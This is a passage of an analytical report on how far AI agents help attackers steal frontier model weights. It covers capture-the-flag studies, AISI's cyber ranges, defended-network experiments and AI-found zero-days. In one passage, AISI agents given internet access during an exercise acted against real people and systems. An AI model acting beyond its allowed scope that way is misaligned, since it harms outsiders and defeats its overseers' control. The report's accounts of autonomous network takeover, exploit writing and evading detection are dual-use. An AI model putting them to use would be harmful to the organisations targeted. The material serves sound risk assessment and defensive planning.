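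The solve-rate column overstates the advantage of using AI, though, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if 50 percent of AI teams and 40 percent of human teams solve one challenge, and 5 percent and 1 percent solve another, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. Their average is about 3.1, even though the AI teams solve only about a third more overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the plain solve rates were 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without, or 1.7 times as high with AI. The advantage also shrinks near the top partly because the ratio has a ceiling. If a human team already solves 60 percent of the challenges, the ratio can't exceed 1.67.

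The teams also chose whether to use AI, so the AI group may have contained more motivated or better hackers to begin with. A later competition strengthens this worry, because strong teams were the most likely to bring an agent. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, but in only 33 of the top 100. The agents' own accounts earned 4.6 percent of the points awarded, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high rankings. If criminals behave like competitors, skilled gangs will run good agents before most amateurs do, even if amateurs would gain more from them.

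### Whether the user's skill still matters

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people work with AI. It followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour university competition with 17 newly written challenges. Participants could use an assistant running Claude models. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but its 2,299 logged chat messages show where people got stuck.

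Experience with AI appeared to make up for some missing security knowledge. Of the participants who knew little about security but had a lot of practice with AI, 64 percent reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither, 85 percent solved one challenge or none. But the study measured AI experience by the number of security challenges someone had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had done some hacking before, even if they rated their own security knowledge as low.

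Many of the failures came from how people used the assistant. Inexperienced users often pasted in the whole challenge, asked the assistant to solve it, and asked again when it failed. This repeated asking worked 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices' attempts in general. People with more AI experience succeeded 62 percent of the time. They broke problems into steps and gave the model details it didn't have, such as an odd delay in a server's replies. One participant with no security background asked the assistant to explain things and used the answers in the next request. This person solved several challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise, and said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

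Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best of them would have come second in the competition, for under $100. The agents used the same models as the students, so their lead over most of the human teams can't be due to newer models. Replacing the human go-between with an agent can therefore make a large difference by itself, which helps to interpret RAND's retest, where both the models and the method changed. The model also matters, since the best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

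The user's hacking skill may hardly matter for a task that an agent can finish alone, but it still seems to matter on longer and vaguer jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it, and the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Those sessions involved coding in general, and hacking may differ. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that in May 2026, people testing the strongest cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI in real environments said the models might still need significant human expertise to operate well.

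Professionals are harder to beat than students. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. It reports that the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates several agents, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Existing agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. So in late 2025, matching a professional on a real network took a purpose-built system made by experts. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The agents also struggled with graphical interfaces and raised more false alarms than the professionals did. A novice may spend days on a false alarm that an expert can quickly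 discard.

### Passive targets and ready-made goals

CTF players know that each challenge has a solution, while someone attacking an AI company doesn't know whether a way in exists and may have to choose among thousands of machines and employees before starting. Participants in the trials receive a target and a goal, and they don't have to plan a campaign, set up servers that investigators can't trace, decide which employee to trick, or find a way to move terabytes of data out unnoticed.

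RAND's challenges also had no active defenders. Tests with active defenders cost much more to build, as Sperisen and colleagues note, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

Participants didn't need to hide, and they acted accordingly. In the university competition, people typically ran the assistant's suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions. That was sensible in a game where mistakes only lost them time. Inside a company that monitors its network, a single command that drew attention could end the operation, and a novice wouldn't know which commands to avoid. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a paper on AI in student hacking competitions, describes behaviour consistent with players using AI systems they couldn't fully supervise or predict.

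Other features of the trials probably make attackers look weaker than they are. RAND gave its participants eight hours, but it defines even an amateur attacker as having several days. A volunteer in a study has less reason to persist than a thief who expects to be paid. The results also go out of date quickly. By the time RAND published the results of its human trial in May 2026, its researchers had evidence that newer agents could solve every challenge in it.

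None of these studies tested a criminal gang that worked together for months, or an insider with access to the weights. The participants were closest to RAND's two lowest attacker classes, so the trials offer little evidence on whether AI could help an OC3 gang do what only states could do before.

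## Tests on hacking challenges and simulated networks

Tests of AI agents working alone give some idea of what a weak attacker could do with the same model, because an operator's skill matters less when the agent needs no help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since 2023, starting with simple tasks and moving on to simulated company networks. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest network it had built, and the model reached its goal in every run.

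### Puzzles and time horizons

AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained, like CTF challenges, and come in four grades: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice task typically requires less than a year of experience, and an expert task requires ten years or more. The best models could do apprentice tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert tasks in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved expert tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

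Challenges like these are becoming too easy to measure differences between the best models. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, cite evidence that success rates on puzzle-style CTFs rose from 6 percent to over 75 percent within twenty months. They also cite Anthropic's figure of 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a public set of challenges. Sperisen and colleagues saw the same problem when an agent solved all of RAND's challenges.

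AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

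AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how the horizon has grown. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, the estimate for growth since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new pace. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the fast growth is probably not specific to AISI's tasks.

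This measure is also nearly too easy for the newest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The models failed so rarely that AISI can't say how long a task would have to be before they became unreliable.

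### What a bigger budget buys

The token limit matters because models do better when they can spend more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent per attempt:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

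Here a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take 200 million.

Weak attackers can afford budgets of this size. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for about 100 average runs. The cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked, matters more to an attacker. It is very high when the budget per attempt is too small for any to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as agents waste tokens on attempts that have already gone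 wrong.

A low token limit can badly understate what a model can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation if the longest task is still 12 hours. The higher limit also made the past year's growth trend about 60 percent steeper. Low limits cut off long tasks first, because an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes an expert an hour and billions on work that takes a week.

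### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A narrow task tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps on different machines. AISI tests whether AI agents can carry out such a sequence on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to explore it, move through several machines and network segments, and take control of the whole network. AISI counts the steps completed, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got.

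A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table also includes Zero Energy, the hardened network that AISI reported on in December 2026.

| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | No complete run; 16 of 32 steps on average |
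| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs complete; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cooling Tower | No complete run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No complete run |
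| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 finished runs successful |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | All 12 runs successful |

Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average on The Last Ones to 22 steps. Ten runs at that average add up to about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for the older Opus 4.6.

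Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent. The later version's better score on The Last Ones could be luck, but its success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely, because the earlier version got stuck there on the ordinary office systems, before reaching the industrial equipment.

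Developers may produce models like these without trying to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will produce similar models, including developers who publish their weights. The best open-weight models already perform about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

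The two ranges were easy targets. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones for the agent to find. Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software that many companies use, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also began inside the network, so the runs did not test whether it could break in, which is the first stage of a weight theft. The results show that an agent can take over a small, poorly protected network once it has access, but they are weak evidence that it could do the same at a frontier AI company.

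### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. This makes it closer to an AI developer than The Last Ones was. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted attack route.

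*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company network with three separately managed groups of Windows systems, which serve the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The agent starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no login for the Windows systems. Its goal is to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research group, which would give it control of that group's Windows machines.

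AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The work involved network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

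An OC1 attacker, an amateur with $1,000 and several days, could afford five median GPT-6.2 Astra runs. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 74 percent on this network, even allowing for the small sample. But AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. It also tested the models alone and didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

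A mistake in the router's settings also made the network easier to attack than its description suggests. It let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can break into a network than about whether they can spread once inside. Still, real networks have such mistakes, and this one remained despite a careful design process.

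AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. That could matter a lot because the goal of the test was to get a password hash. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. No security team watched the network, so nobody could investigate an alert or shut the agent out.

The result is hard to reconcile with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular judged that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI described Zero Energy as hardened, and the same model solved it in every finished run. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards for calling a target hardened. A network can have good settings and still run older software, lack a protection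 and have no security staff.

OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it meets either of two tests. The model must find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it must devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet the Critical threshold. Zero Energy fits the second test better than the first, because the agents had a broad goal and worked out the attack themselves.

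The British authorities treated the result as important despite its limits. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC had expected AI to improve existing techniques up to 2027, but models were devising new ones in 2026, which suggests that the forecast was too cautious.

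### Ranges with active defenders

The best evidence on defended networks comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who let one AI agent attack a network while others defended it. They first ran the attacker without defenders, and it captured 41 percent of the hidden strings across eight scenarios on MHBench, an open-source range. It solved all the small and medium-sized scenarios. It also took over every scenario they tried on a set of professional ranges used to train military and corporate teams.

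They then tried three ways of defending the MHBench networks. One used a single agent on a machine the attacker was likely to pass through. Another put a separate agent on every machine. The third used one agent with full control of all the machines, so it could apply the same protections everywhere. With the best defence, the attacker's success fell from 100 percent to zero on a network of six machines and on another of 30.

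Results on the professional ranges were mixed. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a scenario based on a company, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45 percent, from 11 of 13 to about six.

A smaller defending model did worse in the company scenario. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model and removed some malware, but it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent, but that range excludes this result. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller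 model, though they do report its failure.

These experiments show that active defence can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, but they probably overstate how well it would work against a patient attacker. Every MHBench run lasted 60 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so it would never have succeeded under a 60-minute limit. The attackers in these experiments were also older and weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

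The defenders also had unusual freedom. An agent that can change the settings on every machine can close many security holes quickly, but a company with thousands of employees would hesitate to allow this, because a bad change could stop everyone from working. Some of the protection may also have come from closing holes rather than catching the intruder. In the military scenario, the smaller model succeeded because of protections that were already in place.

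### Stealth and the later stages of a theft

Irregular's results suggest that models are improving faster at breaking into systems than at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra solved all of the network attack challenges, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of the challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent. On evasion, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. The big improvement was apparently in skills that an attacker can use freely when nobody is monitoring the system.

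More computation may not fix this. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and help less when feedback is missing, delayed or unclear, as it often is for an agent trying to stay hidden.

A small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. As a hypothetical example, if each step of a 32-step attack had a 1 percent chance of leading defenders to shut the attacker out, the attacker would avoid being shut out in about 72 percent of attempts (0.99³²). With a 5 percent chance per step, that would fall to about 19 percent. The runs on The Last Ones and Zero Energy can't show which chance is more realistic, because there were no defenders to respond.

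A company with a good security team also benefits when an attack is slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which gives a team working around the clock most of a day to notice something odd. A company that checks its alerts only during office hours could miss the whole attack.

In other ways, the tests may understate the danger. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person directing the agent could each improve the results on Zero Energy. An OC3 gang could provide all three, along with people who know how to stay hidden. It may therefore gain more from the same model than an amateur, who could provide few of these.

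Making tests safer can also make them less realistic. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident during an exercise that compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work in the autumn. Cutting an agent off from the internet is safer, but it may take away information and tools that a criminal's agent would have.

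None of The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy covers a complete weight theft. Zero Energy comes closest, since control of a research network might give a thief an account that can read the weights. But Zero Energy is a small Windows network on the company's own premises, and AISI points out that most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. A company at SL3 would also make the weights hard to copy, even from a staff account. An agent can take a password hash out of the network in an instant because it is only a few bytes long, but the tests did not require an agent to move anything as large as a set of frontier weights past a limit on outgoing traffic.

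## AI-found flaws in real software

Zero-days in real software are a fairer test of AI than simulated networks, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. A simulated network contains only the weaknesses that its builders planted or overlooked. Between 2024 and late 2026, AI went from finding a handful of zero-days to reporting tens of thousands. Very few of them have been used in attacks, partly because an attack takes more work after the flaw is found.

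### From a bug to a break-in

An attacker has to get through four stages before a bug is any use:

1. Find the bug, by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it misbehaves (a method called fuzzing).
2. Prove that it is a vulnerability, meaning that an outsider can reach it and gain something from it. Many bugs do no more than crash a program.
3. Write an exploit that works reliably. Modern systems have protections that make a single flaw hard to use, so this can mean combining several flaws.
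4. Fit the exploit to the target, which may run a different version with different settings, and deliver it without getting caught.

AI has worked at all four stages, but the evidence is weaker for the later stages. Outside experts have confirmed more than a thousand of the flaws that models found. The evidence on exploits comes mainly from laboratory machines and from companies that build or sell AI. The best evidence for the last stage still comes from ranges such as Zero Energy, where nobody was monitoring the network.

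### What the search programmes found

*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists the early cases. In 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a US government contest. In spring 2025, a team at Berkeley used then-current models to find 15 zero-days, and that summer Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

The numbers grew much larger with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme, and didn't release the model to the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic justified this by saying that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed a head start.

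Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple method for finding flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to have flaws. Another copy then filtered out unimportant reports. People chose the software and built the set-up, but almost all the searches ran without further help.

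A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit. Neither flaw would be much use to someone trying to copy model weights.

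The next table combines figures from the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has been Project Glasswing's most persistent critic.

| Programme | Reported flaws | High or critical severity | False reports |
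|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, to May 2026 | 23,019 | 6,202 by the model's estimate | 9.4 percent of 1,752 that experts checked |
| Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, to May 2026 | 2,000 | 400 | Fewer than from human testers, in Cloudflare's view |
| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 | More than 33,000 | Count includes only verified flaws |
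| Anthropic's reports to the curl project, to November 2026 | 45 | None confirmed so far | 19 of the 25 that curl has settled |

Mythos Preview overstated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported flaws that didn't exist. The experts confirmed that 62 percent of the 1,752 reported flaws were high or critical, and that another 28 percent were real but less serious. The partners' total is less certain because it comes from a survey that only some of them answered.

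The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. The 25 settled reports are a small sample from one heavily examined project, and when few real flaws remain, even a good scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Stenberg may also have rejected some real bugs because they weren't security problems. Anthropic's rate of true reports has since improved to 94.2 percent, but VulnCheck suspects that this figure doesn't properly count findings that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates.

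False reports make less work for an attacker than for a maintainer, who has to investigate each one, because an attacker can discard anything that doesn't lead to a working exploit. False reports of memory errors are the easiest to rule out, since automatic tools can confirm whether something went wrong. Logic flaws, such as a way round a login check, have no equivalent test. Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, and flaws in encryption software, including one that let it forge certificates. Both kinds are similar to the weaknesses in permission checks and encryption that RAND thought a criminal gang could exploit but a lone professional couldn't.

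### From flaws to working exploits

AI models got better at writing exploits more suddenly than they got better at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same task of exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched in the browser's next version. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, produced 181 working exploits.

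A broader test ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in ten cases, all on fully patched software, and Opus 4.6 in none. That success rate is low, but an attacker can pay for many runs.

The most useful result for judging what amateurs can do is also the least systematic, an anecdote without a success rate. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. They had a model without the usual restrictions and tools their colleagues had already built. Still, the exploit apparently did not depend on the engineers' own hacking skill.

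The model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no help after the first request. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. It was unusually easy to exploit because several standard protections did not cover that code.

Mythos Preview had less success against harder targets. It found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no remote exploit. Its working Linux exploits, some of which combined up to four flaws, all required an existing account on the machine, so they would help a thief spread through a network but not get into it. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't write a working exploit for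 it. These results are from April 2026 and may not last. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports better vulnerability discovery in the November model.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to hold up better. RAND's higher security levels depend on several layers of defence, and a company may be less secure than it thinks if its layers only make an attack tedious.

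The security consultancy Trail of Bits reports in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) that an OpenAI model did work in one day that would take a skilled researcher weeks. It concluded that expertise was no longer a barrier to this kind of custom testing. But its own experts had chosen the software and told the model which class of bug to look for, and a novice might not know that those were good choices.

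### Why bug-bounty success doesn't carry over

XBOW, which sells AI-driven security testing, announced in June 2025 that its system had reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. That showed that AI could find flaws in live systems, but earning bounties is easier than stealing model weights.

A bug hunter can choose among many companies and move on when one looks secure. Almost any valid flaw counts, even one that leads to nothing valuable. The company has given permission, so the hunter doesn't need to hide and can stop after proving the flaw exists. A weight thief needs a flaw at one of a few companies, and it has to lead towards the weights.

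XBOW (2026) also runs its own benchmark, which has a similar limitation. It measures how many known vulnerabilities a model misses in open-source applications frozen at a vulnerable version. GPT-5 missed 40 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18 percent and GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent. According to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, GPT-5.5 without the source code beat GPT-5 with it. This matters for attacks on a company's private systems, because an outsider usually can't read the code.

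XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that AI testing works. Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of the vulnerabilities. Even if the miss rates are right, they apply only when there is a flaw to find. Suppose a well-defended company's public systems have a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw like those in the benchmark. GPT-5 would then have a 3 percent chance of finding a way in (0.05 × 0.6), and GPT-5.5 would have a 4.5 percent chance (0.05 × 0.9). The better model improves the attacker's chances, but the company is protected mostly because it probably doesn't have such a flaw.

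However, Ciccone (2026) points out in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that an attacker doesn't need a low miss rate, because one way in may be enough.

XBOW rated Mythos Preview's exploit skills lower than Anthropic did. Axios reports that XBOW, in its own tests, found the model "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits" and that it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. The two companies were probably measuring different things. Anthropic's most striking results involved memory errors in software that the model could run and study freely. XBOW tests web applications, and found that models did much worse without access to the live site. So a model that writes excellent exploits in a laboratory may still have trouble adapting one to a system it can't freely experiment on.

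### Single zero-days and zero-days in bulk

RAND scored amateurs 1 and lone professionals 2 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. The OpenBSD search gives a rough idea of what each could now afford. At about $20 a run, an amateur's $1,000 would buy 50 runs and a professional's $10,000 would buy 500. If a thousand runs produce 40 findings, the amateur would get about two and the professional about 20. Many of those findings would be useless for theft, and writing exploits would cost extra.

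Those odds make the professional's score of 2 look too low, at least for someone with an unrestricted model. The amateur's score is harder to judge, because two findings could easily both be useless. But an amateur needs only a better than 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company to change what SL1 must cover, and the overnight exploits suggest that this is plausible.

RAND scored zero-days in bulk 2 for criminal gangs and 1 for anyone weaker. States can stockpile zero-days through vulnerability-reporting laws, but AI offers another source. If the 7,000 runs that produced ten full takeovers had also cost $20 each, the total would have been $140,000. A gang with $1 million could afford that several times over, but a lone professional couldn't.

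Finding the flaws may cost much less than that. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which a group of cooperating agents used 27 million tokens and found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, compared with 21 for agents working separately. At Mythos Preview's list price of up to $125 per million tokens, the group's work would cost at most $3,375, which a lone professional could afford, although CyberScoop thought few organisations could pay for such research.

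So a small team with an unrestricted model can probably now find zero-days in bulk. It would still lack much of what makes a state's collection dangerous. The team needs flaws in the particular software that the AI company runs. Mythos Preview can study commercial products without their source code, but the team has to have a copy of the software, and it won't have copies of the company's internal tools. The team also needs exploits for the hardest layers. Mythos Preview failed to gain remote access to Linux or break the separation between cloud machines, and a weight thief might well have to get past these layers.

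A private stock of flaws also becomes less useful sooner when everyone is searching with similar models. Between September and November 2026, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public list rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck explains that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. An attacker saving flaws for one big operation faces the same risk. A state can keep replacing flaws that get fixed through its researchers and reporting laws, while a small team has to keep paying for searches.

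Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that defenders found with AI. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Todd reports that attackers exploited 14 of all 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. These figures are only mildly reassuring because they cover only reported flaws, so they wouldn't include a zero-day that a gang found with AI and kept secret.

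### The race between exploits and patches

AI helps weak attackers most directly by exploiting known flaws. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can start on an exploit as soon as the patch comes out. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each flaw. The two exploits the researchers published rely on a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what would work against an AI company.

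Faster exploits hurt companies that patch quickly the most. Suppose an exploit used to take 14 days and now takes one. A company that installs patches after ten days used to be safe and is now exposed for nine days. A company that takes 90 days was already exposed for 76 days and is now exposed for 89. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) reports a Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Most organisations were therefore patching too slowly even before AI sped up exploits. A careful AI company might have been patching in time, but now has to patch within a day or so, or make sure that a single unpatched machine doesn't lead to the weights.

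SL1 already requires regular updates, but faster exploits leave much less time to install them. The flaws that defenders find also add to the number of patches to install. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 had more than five times the usual number of patches, and each patch reveals a flaw that remains on any machine that doesn't get it.

Many of the flaws don't have patches yet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings. Its public list covered 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings were new since September, when the list had 202 fixes. People are the bottleneck at nearly every step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates by hand. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers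 who asked for them, so these maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to do the checking.

The 217 fixes understate the progress, though. VulnCheck's count of published vulnerabilities is twice as high, at 442, and Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. The list also leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox. Companies that control their own code seem able to keep up much better than volunteers can, but AI companies also run a lot of software that volunteers maintain.

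### Whether restricted access bought time

Anthropic gave defenders only a short head start before a similar model became available. Mythos Preview went to selected partners on 7 April 2026. By 13 May, Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable and that anyone could use it. Meserole, who runs an industry body for the largest AI developers, argues that the 2026 models fit a trend going back almost two years. If that is right, no single developer could have delayed such abilities for long by holding back one model.

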